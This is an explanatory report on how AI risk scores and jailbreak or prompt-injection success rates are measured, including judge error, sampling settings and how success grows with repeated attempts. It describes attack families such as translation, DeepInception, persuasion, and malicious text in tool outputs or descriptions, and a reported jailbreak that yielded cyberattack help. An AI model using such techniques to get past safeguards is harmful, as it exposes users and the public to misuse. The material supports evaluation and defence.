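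OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data and tells users not to average them. But the calculation treats its inputs as interval data when it subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and adds the ten ratings, counting half a point of autonomy the same as half a point of memory. OWASP advises users to ignore differences within a severity band and act on those that cross a boundary. This avoids false precision, but it means treating a 7.0 the same as an 8.9 and differently from a 6.9.

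AIVSS is most useful before testing, when an assessor has only a description of the agent. Its scores can also help teams choose a fix. When a mild flaw gets a high score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone would leave most of the score in place. OWASP is also developing an SSVC method for AI agents, for teams to use alongside the scores.

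### Grading jailbreaks after the Fable 5 dispute

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak took a major model offline in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks.

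Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic cut off all public access. Access later resumed. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and began working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

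Anthropic published an early draft in July, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on four ratings:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
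- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The ratings add up to an initial level, which graders can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other ratings.

None of the four ratings measures the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, but reliability does affect the rating for capability gain. If only some of a technique's many outputs work, an attacker may need expertise to pick out the good ones, so the gain is smaller. By that logic, unreliability should matter much less when the attacker can check the outputs automatically. Graders can also raise the level because of a single very serious output, even if the technique is unreliable. That makes sense for harms like failure B, where the first success does all the damage.

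Two ratings, discoverability and ease of weaponization, cover the attacker's effort. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 for discoverability. Ease of weaponization applies once the attacker knows the technique, and Anthropic describes it in terms of human effort and skill with language models. A technique that needs thousands of automated attempts but little human work could therefore still rate as easy to weaponize.

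Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. As with equal-ratio bands, adding the four ratings makes sense only if a step means about the same multiple in each. Anthropic makes a looser claim than that, describing the scale as logarithmic "in spirit".

Scores also depend on the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, even if the model's success rate were identical, because every scanner detects the flaw.

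This suits the scale's purpose, which is to let companies and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. A success rate alone wouldn't have settled the June dispute, because it doesn't show whether the outputs gave attackers anything new. CNAS's own proposal also omits the rate. The government would instead judge how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could use it.

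0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers to report flaws in AI models, uses measured proportions. Its score from 0 to 10 gives a 25% weight to the share of tested vendors affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the share of subjects and 30% to how dangerous the output is. But none of these shares is a share of attempts, and the formula has no separate term for whether an affected model complies every time or once in a hundred tries.

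### Likelihood by expert judgement

Other schemes do claim to score risk, but rely on experts for the likelihood. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the ways an attacker could harm a company through its AI agent. Assessors break each harmful outcome into the steps it requires and list the possible routes for each step. They rate every route as low, moderate or high likelihood, based on the attacker's skill and the strength of the defences. The overall likelihood is that of the hardest step, assuming the attacker takes the easiest route for each. A grid then combines likelihood and impact into a score of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9, the same numbers that multiplying two ratings from 1 to 3 would give.

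The method can show the value of a defence that leaves the model's own failure rate unchanged. In the case study, a small business's agent can read customers' emails and query the company's database, and a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' records. Closing one route for sending data out leaves the risk score at 9, because other routes remain, but closing them all lowers it to 3. The agent is still as likely to follow the malicious instructions, so a test that measured only that likelihood would miss the improvement.

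The rule for combining likelihoods is rough. If an attacker has five independent routes that each work 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 67%, not 20%. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 25%, not 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They defend the three-level scales as a deliberate way to limit subjectivity, and suggest that results from attack tests could improve the ratings. To use those results, the method would need to define what success rate counts as moderate.

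The chipmaker NVIDIA has a more elaborate formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, score each hazard from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency gets 1 to 4 points, from "very low probability" to "high probability", and each of the other factors gets 0.5, 1 or 2. Scorers don't need a measured rate, and the points table doesn't define "high probability". Going from the lowest frequency rating to the highest multiplies the score by four, even if the real frequencies differ by a factor of a million.

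Randomness counts as a lack of predictability, so it raises the score. A random hazard gets 2 points and a localised one gets 0.5. If the hazard is also hard to detect, which adds 1 point, its total is twice as high when it is random as when it is localised. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives, but not on how many people are affected or the cost. The worked example gives a disinformation hazard 49 points before controls and 5 after, but no combination of the listed points produces 49.

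In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies. They quote NVIDIA's formula and find it unclear how the company arrives at the component scores. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of a single risk offers little insight, and that comparing risks across models and types of harm is far more valuable. Comparing risks is a fair aim, but multiplying ordinal ratings can get those comparisons wrong.

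### Simulating a score

Some rating-based schemes add a simulation, which makes the result look more like a statistical estimate. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 events from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, into 29 groups and rates each group's likelihood from 0 to 5 according to how its number of incidents ranks against the others. These counts can't give a failure rate. The 42 prompt injection incidents, for example, came from an unknown number of attempts on many different systems.

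Impact gets a rating of up to 5. With *L* for likelihood and *I* for impact, the formula used in the examples converts the two ratings into a value between 0 and 1:

*U* = 1 − e^(−3 × *L* × *I* ÷ 25)

*U* makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the system and its setting, such as how sensitive the use is, how much regulation applies and how much risk remains after safeguards. The curve flattens as *L* × *I* increases. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. Muhammad and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the curve makes the most serious combinations escalate disproportionately.

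In the main example, a general-purpose assistant, the five other ratings add about 0.438 to every score, so two groups with a likelihood rating of 0 still score 0.438. The group with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.770. Since the critical tier starts at 0.85, no failure of this assistant can be rated critical, however frequent or harmful it is.

The simulation recalculates the score thousands of times, randomly varying the likelihood and impact ratings by up to 10% in either direction and the other ratings by small amounts. The published demonstration used 1,000 runs. Prompt injection has a median score of 0.755 and a 90th percentile of 0.771. Muhammad and colleagues present such percentiles as a way to capture rare, severe outcomes.

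But these are percentiles of the score, and a CORTEX score of 0.771 doesn't correspond to any amount of money. Each run recalculates an index rather than simulating a year's failures and the resulting losses. A simulation of losses would produce a $500,000 loss in about 63% of years for failure B and in 0.2% of years for failure C, with no loss in the other years. Someone could use those results to find the chance of losing more than a given amount.

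The spread of the scores also depends on the 10% range, which the researchers chose rather than measured. The range is hard to interpret because the ratings are ordinal, so a likelihood rating of 4.4 has no defined meaning. Two groups have a likelihood rating of 0, which stays the same in every run because 10% of zero is zero. The scores therefore include no uncertainty about likelihood for the groups with the fewest data, even though the database contains two incidents for one and three for the other.

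The simulation does work as a sensitivity check, because it can show whether small changes in judgement would move a failure into another tier. This is useful for audits and risk registers, which Muhammad and colleagues designed the scheme for.

### A measured rate inside the formula

The formula in Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* does include a measured failure rate. Promptfoo makes software that attacks an AI application repeatedly and counts how many attacks succeed. Its score has four parts, runs from 0 to 10 and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. In one of Promptfoo's examples, ordinary people could easily cause a critical failure, and 2 of 10 attempts succeeded. In the table, *s* is the measured attack success rate.

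| Part of the score | Formula | With 2 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact (critical) | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| Exploitability | 1.5 + 2.5*s* | 2.00 |
| Ease for a human attacker | 1.5 × (0.8 + 0.2*s*) | 1.26 |
| Addition for simple attacks | 0.1 + 0.4*s* | 0.18 |
| Total | 6.8 + 3.2*s* | 7.44 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 2.5% to 56%. In the formula, those rates give scores of about 6.9 and 8.6, so the failure could be medium or high. Promptfoo recommends fixing high risks within one to two weeks and medium ones within 30 to 90 days. A test with 200 successes in 1,000 attempts would also score 7.44, and its interval would give scores of only about 7.4 to 7.5, but the score doesn't show which test produced it.

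Promptfoo also suggests automatically blocking a release if the system's overall score is above 7.0. The overall score is at least as high as the worst failure's score. For a failure like the one in the table, a single success in ten attempts gives 7.12 and blocks the release. If the true success rate were 5%, the correct score would be 6.96, just under the limit. About 40% of ten-attempt tests would still find at least one success and block the release, and the rest would find none.

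Once a test has found a success, differences between low success rates barely affect the score. Rates of 0.01% and 1% produce scores that differ by about 0.03. The first success matters far more, because it raises the exploitability part of the score from 0 to at least 1.5. Ten attempts would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs 0.1% of the time, but 5,000 would almost certainly find it, so a longer test can raise the score of a system that hasn't changed.

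Giving low success rates substantial weight makes sense because a 1% rate hardly protects a system from an attacker who can try a thousand times. But the right weight depends on how many attempts attackers will make, which the formula does not include.

The three failures of the customer-service agent show the effect of that omission. Suppose all three are easy to cause, the two leaks (B and C) have critical impact, and the false refund promise (A) has medium impact. With accurately measured rates, A scores 4.9 and the leaks tie again at 6.8, so C still outranks A. A tester could tell the two leaks apart only by recording the results for each target separately.

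## What a measured failure rate depends on

In one study, 31% of 160 requests drew a reply judged harmful from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from 2023. In another study, 83% of the same requests did. Neither result involved a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, got the 31% figure by taking one reply to each. Chouldechova and colleagues got the 83% figure by sending each request 50 times at a high temperature and counting it as a success if any of the 50 replies was judged harmful. They also used a different judge. Both figures are attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model and requests, and a risk team could enter either in a likelihood-times-impact matrix.

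A measured failure rate depends on the model, the set of requests, the sampling settings, the attack procedure and the judge. Changing any one of them can change the rate, and often the ranking too.

### The quantity sought and its estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an ASR to the result of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. Those percentages describe the people in the trial. Doctors want to know the survival rates among future patients, which the trial can only estimate. An ASR likewise estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under particular circumstances.

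Testers rarely spell out those circumstances. Chouldechova and colleagues want them to do so in a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- **Success criteria:** which replies really count as failures, whatever the judge decides.
- **Goal distribution:** what attackers ask for, and how often they ask for each thing.
- **Conditions:** the attacker's access, information and resources, and any other limits on the attack.

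Testers must also say how they combine several attempts on one request into a single result. The test then uses a judge in place of the success criteria and a list of requests in place of the goal distribution.

A comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however large the trials. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its intended probability.

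Published comparisons sometimes fail the first condition. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported an ASR of 89% for their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival. But for each request, they picked the most promising of 392 replies for their own attack and allowed the rival only one. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

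### Temperature and repeated sampling

To find out how much of Huang's result came from the extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 harmful requests. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0.

On the 13B model, the attack success rate (ASR) with one reply per request stayed at about 20% under all settings except the highest temperatures. The ASR with 49 replies per request rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but not over 49 tries, because even a small success rate gives a good chance of at least one success in that many tries.

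The customer-service agent's two leaks, B and C, differ in the same way. Their average rates per attempt are equal, but B is far more likely than C to happen at least once in a year.

The 83% result for the 7B model also makes elaborate attacks look less impressive. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request. The best reached 88% on that model, and many stayed below 60%. Repeating the plain request did nearly as well as the best method, although the two studies used different judges and few services would run a model at a temperature of 2.0.

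At ordinary temperatures, a single reply usually reflects a model's typical behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. A single reply can still miss an uncommon failure, which an attacker needs to produce only once.

### The choice of requests and attacks

A test can use a good judge and still measure the wrong thing if its requests are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of over 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which they considered violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Several requests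 only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden.

Comparing failure rates across kinds of harm is harder still, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. The requests about adult content might be much easier for a model to handle than those about hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the requests in each category reflect what people send to a deployed system. This difficulty matters for a risk matrix because its purpose is to rank different kinds of failure.

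Different test sets can also rank models differently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks for agents. They measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *W* was 0.10, no higher than random rankings would produce. The benchmarks cover different risks, including harmful requests from users and instructions hidden in data, so a model could resist one well and another poorly, in which case no single rate would describe how safe it is.

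Even with an identical attack, models can rank differently depending on where the attack enters the system. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models working as agents with software tools. They placed the same malicious text in either a tool's output or its description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two placements. The attack success rate went from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

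Those two models are extreme cases. Benchmarks usually test only tool outputs, and for the median model, testing only that route would have understated the higher of its two rates by 1.4 percentage points. But a company can't know whether its own model is an exception without testing both routes.

Attacks also have settings, and researchers often publish only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests two families of attack on the open model Mistral-7B with 100 requests. In the table, coverage is the share of requests on which at least one version of the attack worked.

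| | Versions tested | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Second family | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

For the second family, a team could defend an attack success rate of 16%, 81% or 100%, depending on whether it assumes an attacker who picks a version at random, one who knows the best version, or one who tries them all. Some of the gain from trying them all may simply come from having 36 tries at each request.

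### Eight attacks and three judges

The most direct evidence on judges comes from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways:

- **Keyword matching** counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
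- **A trained classifier** gives each reply a risk score, and scores above 0.5 count as successes.
- **A model with a rubric**, Qwen3-30B, checks whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is.

The table gives average ASRs over the three models, with three of the eight attacks shown separately.

| | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
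| Translation attacks | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion attacks | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attacks ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the model with the rubric. Part of the explanation is that 31 of the 50 final Vicuna replies that the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. Such a reply doesn't help the attacker, but keyword matching counts it as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

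In the other rows, the classifier gave the translation attacks a far higher rate than the rubric did and gave DeepInception a far lower one, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Part of the difference may come from how each procedure chose among several replies to the same request.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed how many replies two of the attacks could collect from Vicuna. In the main test, DeepInception got one reply per request and scored 32% under the rubric. An attack based on rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When both could use at most five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. Which attack scored higher therefore depended on the reply limit. The rewriting attack also went from five searches to one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer searches from the effect of fewer replies.

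In a third experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unmodified. With one reply per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 replies per request, at a temperature of 0.8, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

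The models are small, and two of them date from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the best current models fail. The researchers also did not repeat the whole experiment or validate the rubric judge against independent human labels. The judge, Qwen3-30B, was not fully independent of the attacks, because it also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attacks, which it scored highest. These limitations don't justify quoting an ASR without its judge and budget, since testing newer models wouldn't make a poor judge more accurate.

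Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found a similar problem with more recent models and a stronger judge. Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same replies from six models answering 400 requests. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's varied by about two percentage points. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't say which wording was most accurate.

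### How judge errors accumulate

A judge can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real success, or it can report a false positive by counting a harmless reply as a success. For one attempt per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as:

measured ASR = (share of real successes detected × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's replies, but the measured attack success rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge detects 76% of the first system's real failures with a false-positive rate of 16%, and 90% of the second's with a false-positive rate of 30%. Equal overall accuracy on both systems therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison.

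When failures are rare, false positives can outnumber real failures. Suppose a judge detects every real leak of type B but also flags 1% of harmless replies. If the true rate is 0.1%, the measured rate would be about 1.1%. On the risk team's scale, this error raises the likelihood rating from 2 to 3 and the score from 8 to 12.

The team could subtract the expected false positives, but it would have to know the judge's error rate very precisely. If the false-positive rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, false positives alone would account for the entire measured rate. Checking the flagged replies by hand is safer. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would flag about 10 real leaks and 100 harmless replies, which a person could review in a day or so. A less sensitive judge would miss some leaks, so the team should also check a sample of unflagged replies.

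False positives matter more when one successful attempt is enough to count a request as a success, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes if each had 50 harmless replies and the errors were independent. Missed successes matter less here, since a judge that misses one real success may still catch another.

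In practice, judges often have false-positive rates above 1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge had false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. By the same calculation, even the lower rate would produce at least one false success in 50 tries for about 86% of requests.

That figure is probably too high for most tests. The 3.9% comes from a set of replies that excluded outright refusals, which are usually the easiest to judge. Errors on similar replies also tend to occur together, so 50 replies to one request don't give 50 independent chances of a mistake. A tester can avoid both assumptions by measuring how often the full 50-try procedure reports a success that a person would reject.

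*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that such errors can change which attack looks best. For this 2026 study, people labelled 6,642 replies to attacks on four open models. Automated judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The labelled replies were unusually hard to judge because the researchers included only those that another automated judge had flagged.

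In one comparison, an attack that relies on heavy resampling had the highest attack success rate (ASR). After the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful, it had the lowest. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged replies is more likely to include a real success than one with a single flagged reply. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges had limited benefit because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

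### What a likelihood rating has to state

The likelihood of a failure is undefined until someone specifies the conditions. The same model replies to the translation attacks yield an ASR of 2.7% under one judge and 96.0% under another. On the risk team's scale, those rates would give likelihood ratings of 3 and 5. With an impact rating of 4, the scores would be 12 and 20, which are high and extreme risks in the NPSA template.

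A usable entry for failure B might read: "0.1% of single attempts to obtain another customer's records succeeded, using the live system prompt and default temperature. Staff checked every flagged reply against the data policy." A reader can see what this covers and what it leaves out, such as attackers who keep trying. If the entry were only "likelihood 2", nobody could tell whether a later change to 3 reflected a worse model, a longer test or a new judge.

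Documenting the test conditions lets someone else repeat the test and object to particular choices, but it doesn't make those choices right. For example, a rate measured on requests that no attacker would send is irrelevant even if the team documents it fully.

### When a fixed protocol is enough

A risk team might reply that it doesn't need the true rate because it only wants to rank its failures. It could argue that if it uses the same requests, settings, number of attempts and judge every time, any bias will affect all the results equally.

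There is good evidence that safety rankings hold across wordings when the differences between models are large. In Zhang's study, the twelve rankings of six models mostly agreed, with an average Kendall's *τ* (a measure on which 1 means identical order) of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe and MiniMax M2 as the safest under almost every wording. The order of the models in between was less stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places between at least two of the wordings in 83.6% of the samples.

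*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, reports a similar result. On one of its two sets of tests, the ASR was 13.8% when both judges had to rate an attack as successful and 30.9% when either was enough. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under every rule. Nguyen and colleagues' three judges also ranked the three models in the same order on average, although they disagreed about the attacks.

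But these rankings compare models on a single test, whereas a risk matrix ranks different failures of one system. The assumption that bias affects everything equally is much less plausible for a risk matrix. Across Zhang's twelve wordings, the measured rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, while the rate for harassment requests didn't vary. A company that always used the same wording would get a stable ranking of those two failures, but copyright's position would depend heavily on which wording it happened to choose.

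Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardising a test is not sufficient, because the same judge can have different error rates on different systems or attacks. They cite a report that judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models. Also, if developers train a new version of a system on the test requests, its score will improve even if it is no safer against other requests.

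A fixed protocol works best for tracking one failure in one system over time, for example to see whether a repair has reduced the rate. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over a conversation, recommends using the same judge in direct comparisons and checking new judges against existing ones. The team still has to check the judge on replies from before and after the repair, because a change in the model's style can alter the judge's error rate. The team also needs test requests that the developers haven't used for training, and attacks through every route that matters in practice. With those checks, a fall from 10% to 1% is good evidence of improvement, even if neither figure is exactly right.

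Failure rates measured by different procedures can still be compared, provided that they estimate the same kind of quantity, such as the probability of failure in one real conversation. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where the English and French tests need different wording but should share one definition of toxicity. Similarly, the customer-service company can use different requests and judges for its two failures. To detect a false refund promise, a judge has to compare the reply with the refund policy, and to detect a leak, it has to recognise customer records.

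## How the chance of failure grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again, so the success rate of single attempts gives little idea of what a thousand attempts would achieve. A success curve plots the chance of at least one success against the number of attempts. Two failures that are equally likely on the first attempt can have very different curves.

### The formula for repeated attempts

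Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that two in a row fail is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that all *N* fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In every other case there is at least one success, so:

chance of at least one success in *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

For failure B, the data leak with the same rate on every target, *p* is 0.001. The chance that none of 1,000 attempts causes a leak is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one leak. For small numbers of attempts, the chance of a leak is close to *N* × *p*, so ten attempts have about a 1% chance. With more attempts, the chance grows more slowly. An attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50% chance and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

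The formula holds only if *p* is the same on every attempt and no attempt affects another. Sending the same text in fresh conversations comes close to meeting these conditions, but they fail when an attacker learns from each refusal. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes such adaptive attacks from its analysis. A forecast based on the first attempt's success rate will be too low if the attacker improves with practice, and too high if the service blocks accounts after ten suspicious messages and the attacker can't open new ones.

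The formula also explains why a refusal is weak evidence of safety. Nguyen and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests rose sharply with 100 repetitions. They suggest that safety training may make harmful replies rarer without ruling them out, but they present this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be incoherent replies that the judge wrongly accepted.

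### Equal averages, unequal targets

For failure C, the formula has to be applied to each target separately. Only 0.2% of targets ever leak, and those leak on half of the attempts against them, so the chance of a leak after *N* attempts on one target is 0.2% × (1 − 0.5ᴺ), which never exceeds 0.2%.

| Attempts on one target | Chance of at least one leak, B | Chance of at least one leak, C |
|---|---|---|
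| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.2% |

Putting C's average rate of 0.1% into the formula gives B's curve, which overestimates the chance of a leak after 1,000 attempts by a factor of about 300. Using an average this way never underestimates the chance, provided the attempts on each target are independent, because for a given average rate, repeated attempts are most likely to cause a leak when all targets are equally vulnerable. When targets differ, extra attempts add less, because easy targets have mostly leaked already and very hard targets remain unlikely to leak.

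Real success rates are also unequal. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, and at least one of 200 would almost always have succeeded. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, or attempts on the same case must have tended to fail together.

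With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded. Newer models may do better. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have been enough to reach 82%. The average alone therefore doesn't predict the effect of repeated attempts, so NIST's advice to look at individual tasks as well is sensible.

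### Where the power law comes from

The chance that a single request withstands every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, for example, the request has a 90% chance of withstanding one attempt and an 81% chance of withstanding two. The average of this chance over many requests usually falls much more slowly, as Brown and colleagues found for mathematics problems and Hughes and colleagues found for jailbreaks. In both cases, once attempts had succeeded on most requests, the share on which none had succeeded roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided that share by about the same number.

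In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed how exponential curves can add up to a power law. The table illustrates this with an invented set of 1,000 requests, and its last three columns give the expected number of unbroken requests.

| Requests | Success rate per attempt | After 30 attempts | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
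| 900 | 10% | 38.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 1% | 66.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 8.7 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| All 1,000 | | 114.5 | 12.1 | 1.19 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves roughly a tenth as many unbroken requests, even though every row follows an exponential. The easy requests are broken first, so those that remain are increasingly hard to break. After *N* attempts, most of the unbroken requests have a success rate below about 1/*N*, and the shape of the curve depends on how common such low rates are.

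Schaeffer and colleagues proved a precise version of this. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *N*^(−*b*). Under mild conditions, a decline of this form also implies that pattern of rates near zero. A small *b* means many nearly unbreakable requests and a slow decline. In the table, *b* is about 1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts the proof to show that the unbroken share falls faster than any power law if very low rates are scarce enough.

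Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against Hughes and colleagues' results for 159 harmful requests. The curves for individual requests were exponential for every model, as the formula predicts. The average across requests followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. Attackers had gotten that model to comply with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no requests were nearly impossible to break and slowed the rise in the average.

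### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Testers can measure the curve directly up to the number of attempts they make on each request. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeeded, and a tester wants the chance of at least one success in five. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten results, and 56 of them include no successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed 20% into the formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. Testers can't use the picking method to estimate the chance of success in 1,000 attempts from only ten results. For that, they need a model of how success rates vary between requests.

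*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER. Testers make *n* attempts on each request and count the successes. They then assume that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density at success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1), and its average is α/(α + β). A low α puts many requests near a rate of 0, and a low β puts many near 1.

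SABER picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. This is better than fitting a curve to the observed percentages, because a request with no successes in ten attempts may still have a success rate of a few per cent. Averaging (1 − *p*)ᴺ over the fitted distribution gives a product of *N* fractions:

unbroken share = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1)

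Each fraction is the share of the remaining requests that withstand the next attempt. For large *N*, the product is close to a constant times *N*^(−α), so α is the exponent of the power law. The constant is Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers.

Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation to check their fitting method. The table shows the curve these values produce.

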